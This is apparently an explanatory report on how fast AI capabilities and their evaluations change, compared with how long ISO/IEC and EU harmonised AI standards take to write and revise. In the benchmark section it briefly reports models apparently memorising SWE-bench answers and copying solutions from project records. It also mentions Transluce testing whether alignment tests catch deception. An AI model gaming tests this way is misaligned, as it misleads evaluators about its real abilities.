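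| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

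Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

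### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most detailed report to come from inside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work began two months before Anthropic announced the October arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined internal benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

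Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By these estimates, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

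Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the composite Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's score on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Benchmarks still matter in this kind of assessment, but METR uses them to measure a rate of change, which is uncertain because it depends on how the benchmarks are chosen and combined.

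Inside access did improve the measurement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, judging from released models alone, the rise might have been a single jump with the Mythos model. Scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. The interviews helped explain the speed-up. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

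METR also had the results of informal polls on the company's messaging system, in which staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, research as a whole might speed up by less, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a model to train.

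Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence they affected. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

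### More access, but fewer people who can check

Another university could have repeated HELM, the 2022 comparison of 30 models, for a modest sum, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment. A second team would need the company's permission, and the models and staff would have changed by the time it arrived. If two assessors reached different conclusions about two companies, readers couldn't easily tell whether the companies differed or only the assessors' access did. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

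When fewer people can check the evidence, the assessor's independence matters more. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with banking makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

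But METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It published its objections to Anthropic's survey, including the miscounted answer, and told readers that the August estimate was closer to two than the public wording suggested. A repeatable test on released models would have missed evidence that METR considered essential for judging how fast a company's research is accelerating. A public test is still much better for comparing models or checking a developer's claimed score.

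The assessment was also quick: METR published it seven days after the work ended and 85 days after it began, little more than a third of the time Active Site's laboratory trial took. But the methods are so new that every company negotiates its own terms, and OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a short-form standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its time at OpenAI. Readers could then compare the conditions of different assessments, even if they couldn't repeat the work.

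## How long does an ISO/IEC standard take to write and to revise?

An ISO/IEC standard must go through a series of drafts and international votes before it is published, and a committee that later wants to change the text must repeat most of those steps. By contrast, a private group such as the AI Evaluator Forum can publish a standard as soon as its members agree on the text.

Until 5 October 2026, JTC 1, the joint committee in which ISO and IEC do much of their work on AI, followed its own version of the rules, which ISO/IEC (2024) published as a supplement. A single rulebook for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 then replaced it. Committees wrote nearly all of today's AI standards under the old rules and will revise them under the new ones.

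### From proposal to publication

The current rulebook from ISO/IEC divides a project into seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time set by the rules | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores a subject | Up to 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides | Two thirds in favour, and experts from four or five countries |
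| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | None | Agreement in the group |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating countries in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks (8 under the old JTC 1 rules) | The same as for enquiry |
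| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | |

A draft can meet one condition of the enquiry vote and fail the other. Suppose 24 participating countries vote 17 to 7 in favour, and 12 other countries vote 8 to 4 in favour. Support among the participating countries is 71%, which is enough. But 11 of the 36 total votes (31%) are negative, which is too many, so the draft fails. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

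The committee stage is hard to predict because the rules don't limit the number of drafts. Countries have at least eight weeks to comment on each one, and the secretariat then has up to four weeks to compile the comments. If the committee can't settle them at a meeting, it has 12 weeks to send out another draft. One extra round can add about half a year. The chair can skip the stage if the working group's experts already agree.

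Overall time limits restrain this somewhat. Under the old JTC 1 rules, each project had 18, 24 or 36 months to reach publication, depending on its track. The enquiry draft was due 12 months before the publication deadline, so the 18-month track left only six months to write a draft and deal with comments. A committee could get one extension of up to nine months.

The new rules have no tracks and give every project 36 months to reach the approval stage. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The central office automatically cancels a project that misses its deadline or hasn't reached the enquiry stage six months before the deadline.

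For projects that would have been on the 36-month track, the new timeline is looser in one respect, although ISO calls it stricter, because the limit now ends when the final draft is ready instead of at publication. Sending out that draft can then take 12 weeks, the vote takes six and publication up to six more. The longest permitted time is therefore about 41 months, or 53 with the extension, compared with 36 and 45 under the old rules. These totals exclude preliminary work and the proposal vote, because time is counted only from when the project enters the committee's work programme.

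### ISO/IEC 27090, from 2022 to 2026

Time limits don't show how long projects take. ISO/IEC 27090 gives organisations guidance on attacks against AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model. A working group in JTC 1's security subcommittee started work on it in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*.

According to ISO/IEC's project record, comments on a committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. ISO/IEC published the enquiry draft in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and voting on it had closed by 10 July, according to the same record. ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 12 March 2026, though the edition it put on sale is dated June (ISO/IEC, 2026). It published the standard on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

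Only the project's starting year is known, so it could have taken between 45 and 57 months. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the old limit, which was 45 months with an extension. Either the group's work in 2022 was partly preliminary, so the limit ran from a later date, or ISO and IEC didn't apply the limit strictly.

If the committee held each vote once and at its usual length, the proposal, committee draft, enquiry and final votes took 40 weeks, about a fifth of the total time at most. The rest went on writing, dealing with comments and waiting. After an enquiry vote, the secretariat has 16 weeks to prepare the final text, but in this case 35 weeks passed before ISO and IEC registered it. Publication took another 31 weeks, compared with a maximum of 26 under the old rules.

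The approval stage allows no technical changes, so the guidance describes attacks as the group understood them four to seven months before publication.

One project can't show the average time, and this one had a difficult subject. According to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, work began in the year ChatGPT appeared, and AI changed a great deal while the group was writing.

### Review is not revision

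A committee must review a new ISO standard within five years, but the review may end with no change to the text.

Under the old JTC 1 rules, a systematic review began with a 20-week ballot. Countries voted on whether to confirm the standard, revise or amend it, or withdraw it, and a simple majority usually decided. They also reported whether they used it, because the rules recommended withdrawing a standard that fewer than five countries had adopted or used. The secretariat then proposed a decision, which stood unless somebody objected within eight weeks. If somebody did, the committee had to decide within six months of the end of the ballot. If the decision was to revise the standard, the text went back through the drafting and voting stages.

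A committee could start a revision at any time by passing a resolution, and a single country could ask for an early review.

Committees keep this freedom under the stability dates that replace systematic review from May 2027. A committee must decide what to do with a standard before its date arrives, and it can bring the date forward. But each confirmation can last up to 12 years, whereas the old rules normally called for another review after five. A committee that gives a new standard five years and then confirms it for 12 can leave the text unchanged for 17 years, and it may confirm it again after that.

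The change is larger for a Technical Specification, which committees use when a subject is still developing. JTC 1 used to review one after three years and recommended confirming it only once, for a total life of six years. Now it has the same limits as an International Standard. A committee can still choose an earlier review date for a fast-moving field like AI, but the rules no longer call for one. But a Publicly Available Specification, which is for urgent needs and has a lower voting threshold, lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document first.

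The switch also seems to leave a gap of about seven months in which no scheduled review starts under either system, although committees can still open revisions themselves. Reviews under way on 5 October 2026 continue, but no new ones begin after that date, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing from the Japanese Standards Association.

### How long a second edition can take

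Suppose a committee leaves a standard alone until its first review, then decides to revise it and uses all the time allowed. The months between the first and second editions are:

| Step | Old rules, 18-month track | Old rules, 36-month track | New rules, no extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the review | 60 | 60 | 60, including the decision |
| Ballot of 20 weeks | 4.6 | 4.6 | – |
| Decision after the ballot | 6 | 6 | – |
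| Revision | 18 | 36 | 41.5 |
| Total | 88.6 (7.4 years) | 106.6 (8.9 years) | 101.5 (8.5 years) |

An extension raises the longest times to about 9.6 years under the old rules and 9.5 under the new ones. A stability date is given as a calendar year and runs to the end of December, so the wait for a standard published in January could also be almost a year longer than the table shows.

The actual time can be longer, because these totals apply only if the first review leads to a revision. If the committee confirms the standard instead, the wait for the next review starts again.

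A committee can work much faster. It can open a revision while the current edition is still at the enquiry stage, before publication. A revision needs no new proposal vote, and the chair can skip the committee stage. If the enquiry vote leads to no technical changes, the text goes straight to publication. The vote and publication take at most 18 weeks, plus the time to write the draft.

At least one country will probably want something changed. The secretariat then has 16 weeks to prepare the final text, the central office has 12 weeks to send it out, and the final vote and publication take up to 12 more. Including the enquiry vote, these steps take up to 52 weeks. ISO/IEC 27090 took about 18 months to complete them.

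A committee can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has published. This takes up to 22 weeks: a four-week ballot on whether to begin, the usual 12-week enquiry vote and up to six weeks for publication. AEF-1 could in principle become an International Standard this way if its owner agreed and a committee wanted it. But if the enquiry vote shows that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends or the document moves to the ordinary process.

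Publishing an outside document as a Publicly Available Specification is quicker still. It requires only one ballot, which the chair can start. The ballot lasts eight weeks and needs a simple majority. The specification is less settled than an International Standard, and competing specifications on the same subject may exist.

ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency to update a standard that needs frequent changes, or publish the standard as a database with its own procedures. Either could suit a standard with a long list of entries that go out of date at different times. A committee that wants an agency has to tell the central office early, so it has to foresee the need for frequent changes while it is still writing the standard.

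### How long revisions have taken

ISO/IEC 27000, an overview of information security management, comes from the same subcommittee as ISO/IEC 27090. Editions came out in 2014, 2016 and 2018, but ISO/IEC (2026) didn't publish the sixth until 3 July 2026. The document is only 11 pages long, so its length can't explain the eight-year gap. The five-year review cycle didn't produce either the two-year or the eight-year intervals. How often a standard changes depends largely on whether its committee sees a reason to change it.

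ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, went 11 years between editions. According to NSF, a certification organisation, ISO set 16 September 2026 as the publication date for the successor to the 2015 edition. NSF expected certified organisations to have about three years to switch, so some could still be using the 2015 edition in 2029, 14 years after it was published.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing an organisation's AI work, is still in its 2023 edition. deGRANDSON, a company that sells training in ISO standards, says it is widely considered technically weak and expects an early revision, but this forecast is not a committee decision. If the committee opened a revision in January 2027 and used all the time the rules allow without an extension, the second edition would come out in mid-2030. Certified organisations would then probably need time to switch to it.

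The committee responsible for ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard that defines AI terms, took up an amendment on generative AI instead of waiting for the standard's first review in 2027. An amendment changes part of a standard, and countries can comment only on that part. It doesn't save much voting time, because it passes through the same stages as a full revision. The rules allow only two separate amendments to a document, and a third requires a new edition.

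### Why consensus takes time

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition" on important issues from any significant group. If such a group keeps objecting, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they can go ahead if they fail, and the objectors can appeal. The committee must also respond to every comment on its drafts. ISO27001security attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree, but acknowledges that this effort also makes the standards worthwhile and generally acceptable.

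Consultation within each country takes up much of the time. A few experts could answer a technical question in an afternoon, but they couldn't say whether thirty countries would accept the answer. Each delegate presents a national position, which the national body has to work out with companies, officials and other interested groups at home. The rules therefore discourage delegates from raising substantial new points at a meeting, where the others have no chance to consult.

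In return, an International Standard gets wider acceptance than a document from a single company or laboratory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives such standards special status, and the WTO judges whether a standard qualifies partly by how open and impartial the process of writing it was. National standards bodies can adopt the text as their own standard, so a supplier may be able to follow one document in many markets. ISO and IEC also normally won't publish a standard until the holders of any known patents it depends on have said whether they will license them on reasonable terms.

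Slow revision has some value, because a company that has trained its staff and paid for an audit doesn't want the requirements to change every few months. The stability date is meant to tell such users how long they can expect the text to stay the same. Stability helps less when the subject is changing, because the text can then commit people to outdated advice.

Some of the delay, however, does not lead to wider agreement. The rulebook contains a warning to national bodies against long periods of "dead time". If ISO/IEC 27090 had kept to the time limits after its enquiry vote, it would have been published about five and a half months earlier without depriving any country of a vote.

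## How long have the European Union's harmonised standards for AI taken?

The EU's first harmonised standard for AI took about 41 months, from the European Commission's request in May 2023 to the standard taking legal effect in October 2026. The drafting and voting resemble ISO's, but the Commission starts the process and decides whether the standard gets legal force. The standards support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or AI safety components in medical devices. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards weren't ready.

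### From request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request, with the legal requirements to cover and a deadline.
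2. A technical committee writes the drafts. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
3. In the public enquiry, the national bodies publish a draft, collect comments from anyone interested, and vote on it.
4. In the formal vote, the national bodies approve or reject the final text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and gives the protection that the law requires.
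6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

Companies can buy and follow a standard as soon as CEN and CENELEC publish it, but only the last step, citation, creates the presumption of conformity. An annex to each cited standard shows which articles of the AI Act the standard's clauses cover. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

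The Commission follows the work on the standards closely, though it doesn't write them. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft. One reason is that when the Commission relied on outside consultants, it often found problems so late that it had to reject finished standards or send them back. Another is a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice described the Commission's duty to monitor this work in detail.

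### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. That would have given companies 15 months to use the standards before the high-risk rules applied. The deadline gave the drafters 23 months, whereas ISO and IEC allow a new project up to 36 months just to reach the approval stage.

In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC said that they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews, 2025). In June, the Commission replaced its request with an amended one, C(2025) 3871, based on the final text of the law. The amended request extended the deadline only to August 2025 (European Parliament research service, *AI Act* timeline, 2025, updated October 2026), a date that CEN and CENELEC had already said they would probably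 miss.

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | 0 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | 14 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends its request | 25 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the extended deadline | 27 |
| October 2025 | They agree on a shortcut, and the public enquiry on quality management begins | 29 |
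| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules | 30 |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the quality management standard | 37 |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law | 38 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the quality management standard | 41 |

The quality management standard, EN 18286, covers how providers of high-risk AI organise their work so that their systems comply with the Act. BSI, the British standards body, issued the draft, prEN 18286, for public comment on 30 October 2025 (*BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC reported that they approved the standard in June 2026 (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026), but Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July. It also gives 14 October as the date the standard took effect,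 after the Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

For this standard, at least, most of the 41 months went on writing a text that was ready for a vote. About 29 months had passed before the public saw a draft. The enquiry, the handling of comments and the approval took about eight more, and the Commission's assessment and the citation took three or four.

On 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to the Parliament's researchers. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 18 documents that JTC 21 had published and 35 in development. But the published documents include a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists and a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, neither of which covers any of the ten subjects that the Commission requested.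 The standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity were still drafts.

CEN and CENELEC say that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but it can't replace the separate standards that the Commission requested on each of these subjects. It helps a company meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but the company still has to find its own way of showing that, for example, its training data are good enough.

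### Why the drafting took so long

The AI Act is a product safety law that also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) accepted that this combination might be a new challenge for standards. A committee writing a standard for lifts can set a safety margin for the cable and test it. For software that ranks job applicants, experts can measure how often it rejects women and men with similar qualifications, but they also have to agree on how large a difference is acceptable, which is partly a political question.

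The Commission asked for standards on many such subjects at once, though Adam Leon Smith says in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that some sources overstate the number of standards, putting it as high as 40. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and built a public website that tracks the drafts, also describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen. It has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. A larger committee can divide up the writing, but it also produces more comments, and more people have to accept each answer.

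Many of these people were new to the work. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, JTC 21 asked national standards bodies to support newly appointed experts and to make sure their comments were high-quality and reflected a national consensus. Consumer groups, trade unions and children's rights organisations also took part, which the Commission says is much more common here than for other product safety laws. They brought knowledge of fundamental rights that engineers may lack, but may have had less experience writing standards.

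Money for experts is limited too. StandICT, an EU-backed programme, has given more than 900 European experts over €7 million, or roughly €8,000 each, according to the European Commission. The programme covers information technology standards in general, and CEN and CENELEC get separate grants for the AI standards. In September 2025 their technical boards, which oversee the committees, stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the pause would last until the requested standards had been through their enquiries. The boards evidently thought that JTC 21 couldn't do both at once.

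These explanations come mostly from people involved in the process, and none of these people has measured how many months each cause added. The timing of the law probably mattered too, because for the first 14 months after the request, the drafters were writing standards for a law whose text could still change.

Only rough comparisons are available for judging whether AI standards are unusually slow. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of products with digital elements, came into force in December 2024. Its first supporting standard came out about 23 months later, on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, the first AI standard, between 22 and 23 months after the AI Act came into force in August 2024. The two standards therefore took about the same time,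 measured from when each law came into force and not from the request for standards. EN 18286 also took less time than ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on attacks against AI systems, which needed at least 45 months. Two first standards are too few to establish a normal drafting time, but their similar timing makes it harder to blame the delay on AI alone, and the Commission's deadline was also very short.

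### Publishing first and answering comments later

On 14–16 October 2025 the technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry vote could be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication. The boards aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026.

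ISO also skips the final vote and publishes a text directly after the enquiry if the comments lead to no technical changes. The European measure goes further by letting CEN and CENELEC publish a text before anyone has dealt with requests for changes.

Most of the time saved probably comes from answering those comments later. Under ISO's rules, preparing and sending out a final draft after the enquiry can take 28 weeks, while the final vote takes no more than eight. If the European procedure divides its time similarly, dropping the vote but still answering every comment first would save little time.

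CEN and CENELEC argue that the process remains open, because every draft still goes through a public enquiry in which all national members can vote. They call the measures a temporary response to urgent demand. Smith describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation and governance, and sees a tension between meeting the law's deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

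The enquiry vote protects countries against a text that most of them reject. It gives less protection to a country that objects to only one clause of a draft, which has to vote against the whole text or accept the clause until the next version. Consumer groups and trade unions, which rely on persuading the drafters, may lose more. The next version could take a long time, since it needs its own drafting and approval, and the Commission has to assess and cite it before it creates a presumption of conformity. But companies without any standard have to interpret the law by themselves, so an imperfect first edition may serve them better than a good one that arrives after the rules apply.

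It is unclear whether EN 18286 used the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC did not mention a formal vote when they announced the approval, but the eight months between the start of the enquiry and the approval would have left time for one.

A small drafting group also makes it more important to know who the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had already complained to the European Ombudsman that JTC 21's membership and minutes were not public and that big technology companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It called standardisation a private activity and said it could not interfere in the technical content as long as the drafters followed EU law and met the Act's requirements. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission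 to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The law that postponed the rules

Missing standards matter because companies planned to rely on them. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls them "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI in its Digital Omnibus package.

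Under the proposal, the rules would have applied after a transition period that began once harmonised standards and common specifications were in place, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring would have applied by 2 December 2027 at the latest, even without standards.

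The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, dropped this link and set fixed dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The reasons for the delay given in the preamble include the late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

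The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The EU's legislators took just over eight months to change the AI Act, much less time than JTC 21 took to write one standard.

Fixed dates let companies plan, and they remove a possible incentive to delay the standards. Under the original proposal, a company that wanted the rules to start later would have had a reason to slow the drafting, at least until the final date. But if the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless the EU changes the law a second time.

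The Commission cited EN 18286 three to four months after CEN and CENELEC approved it. If it cites the other standards as quickly, those approved by about August 2027 could still have legal effect when the first rules apply that December. A draft that met the late-2026 target would leave companies more than half a year to prepare.

The postponement also gave companies 16 more months to release systems for credit scoring and the other listed uses that may never have to meet the requirements. As amended, the AI Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, further units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

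### Frontier models fall under other rules

None of this delayed the EU's rules for frontier models. The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission began to enforce these on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists some of the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For now, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

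The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The EU postponed one set of rules partly because its standards were late, but began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models although nobody had started to write harmonised standards for them. JTC 21's delays are therefore good evidence of how quickly the European system can produce a standard, but not that outdated standards have held back the testing of frontier models in Europe.

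Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a bank's supplier builds credit-scoring software on a frontier model, the software is a high-risk system and has to satisfy the high-risk rules, whatever the model's developer has done. The European Union's 2026 law allows for such cases by including systems based on general-purpose models in its list of technologies that outside assessors may be qualified to check. The list has a separate entry for emerging technologies such as agentic AI.

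A harmonised standard for testing frontier models themselves would have to start with a new request. If the Commission made one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would take legal effect in about June 2030.

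## How do the two timescales compare, step by step?

Under the rules that JTC 1 followed until October 2026, countries had 20 weeks to vote on whether a published standard needed changes. METR's test of AI models changed considerably over a period of the same length. On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page of time horizons. It then enlarged its task suite, corrected a mistake in its calculations and added six more models, each of which takes at least one to two weeks to test. On 8 May 2026, exactly 20 weeks after adding Opus 4.5, it warned that its tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

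One test in one busy winter proves little, so a general comparison needs more tests and a single rule for dating them.

### How long tests have lasted

A test's useful life can be measured from its release to the first dated statement, by its maker or a leading user, that it no longer measures the strongest models. Launching a successor with new items counts as such a statement. The extension in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) does not count as a successor, because METR kept 155 of the 170 original tasks.

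| Test | Start | End | Months | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | March 2025 | 64 | Superseded |
| MMLU | September 2020 | January 2025 | 52 | Saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | Failed assumption |
| METR's suite, with its extension | March 2025 | May 2026 | 14 | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | March 2026 | 12 | Saturated |
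| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 | Failed assumption |
| METR's trial with programmers | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 | Failed assumption |
| METR's extension alone | January 2026 | May 2026 | 3 (99 days) | Saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | None yet | 37 so far | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | None yet | 23 so far | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | None yet | 9 so far | – |

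The eight tests that have ended had a median lifetime of 13 months, or 14 without METR's extension, which overlaps with the full suite. If the three tests still in use are included, the median is between 14 and 18 months, depending on how long ARC-AGI-3 lasts.

Some of the end dates involve judgement. MMLU's is the month its lead author helped to launch Humanity's Last Exam. For METR's suite, the May warning is a clearer end than 5 March 2026, when Cotra called the suite "nearly saturated" only 35 days after the extension came out. A nearly saturated suite still measures something, and METR went on publishing results from this one. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so any horizon estimate above 16 hours depends on those few tasks.

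The reasons for retiring a benchmark also overlap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass these, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark was also close to saturation. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that the model remembered the answers.

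OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, as the replacement. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. A model that failed all the broken problems could score only about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of them. Some passes probably came from tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

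ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest case to classify. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, about eight months after the benchmark's launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% for an earlier model on 3 September, little more than five months after the launch. Both results come from an adapted set-up, which preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects.

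On the standard set-up, ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Under the rule, the test is therefore still in use, but someone who wants to know the most a model can do might reasonably say that it lasted eight months, or five.

### Are tests wearing out faster?

The two longest completed lifetimes belong to the two oldest tests, and the shortest belongs to the newest. This is weaker evidence that test lifetimes are getting shorter than it appears, because the table would show some of this pattern even if nothing had changed. A test released in January 2026 can have a completed lifetime only if that lifetime ended within 11 months. Any test from that month that will last five years is still in use, so it isn't yet counted in the average.

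Tests in the same series provide better evidence. In TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, says that ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for five years, until reasoning models appeared, whereas models from November and December 2025 saturated ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 therefore lasted eight or nine months, although the same foundation had designed it to be harder.

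El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, also think that the cycle has shrunk from years to months. They repeat advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, to leave room for improvement. However, a low starting score has not guaranteed that a benchmark lasts. Models started much lower on ARC-AGI-2, which lasted 12 months, than on MMLU, which lasted 52. How fast models improve on a particular kind of task matters at least as much as how much they have to improve.

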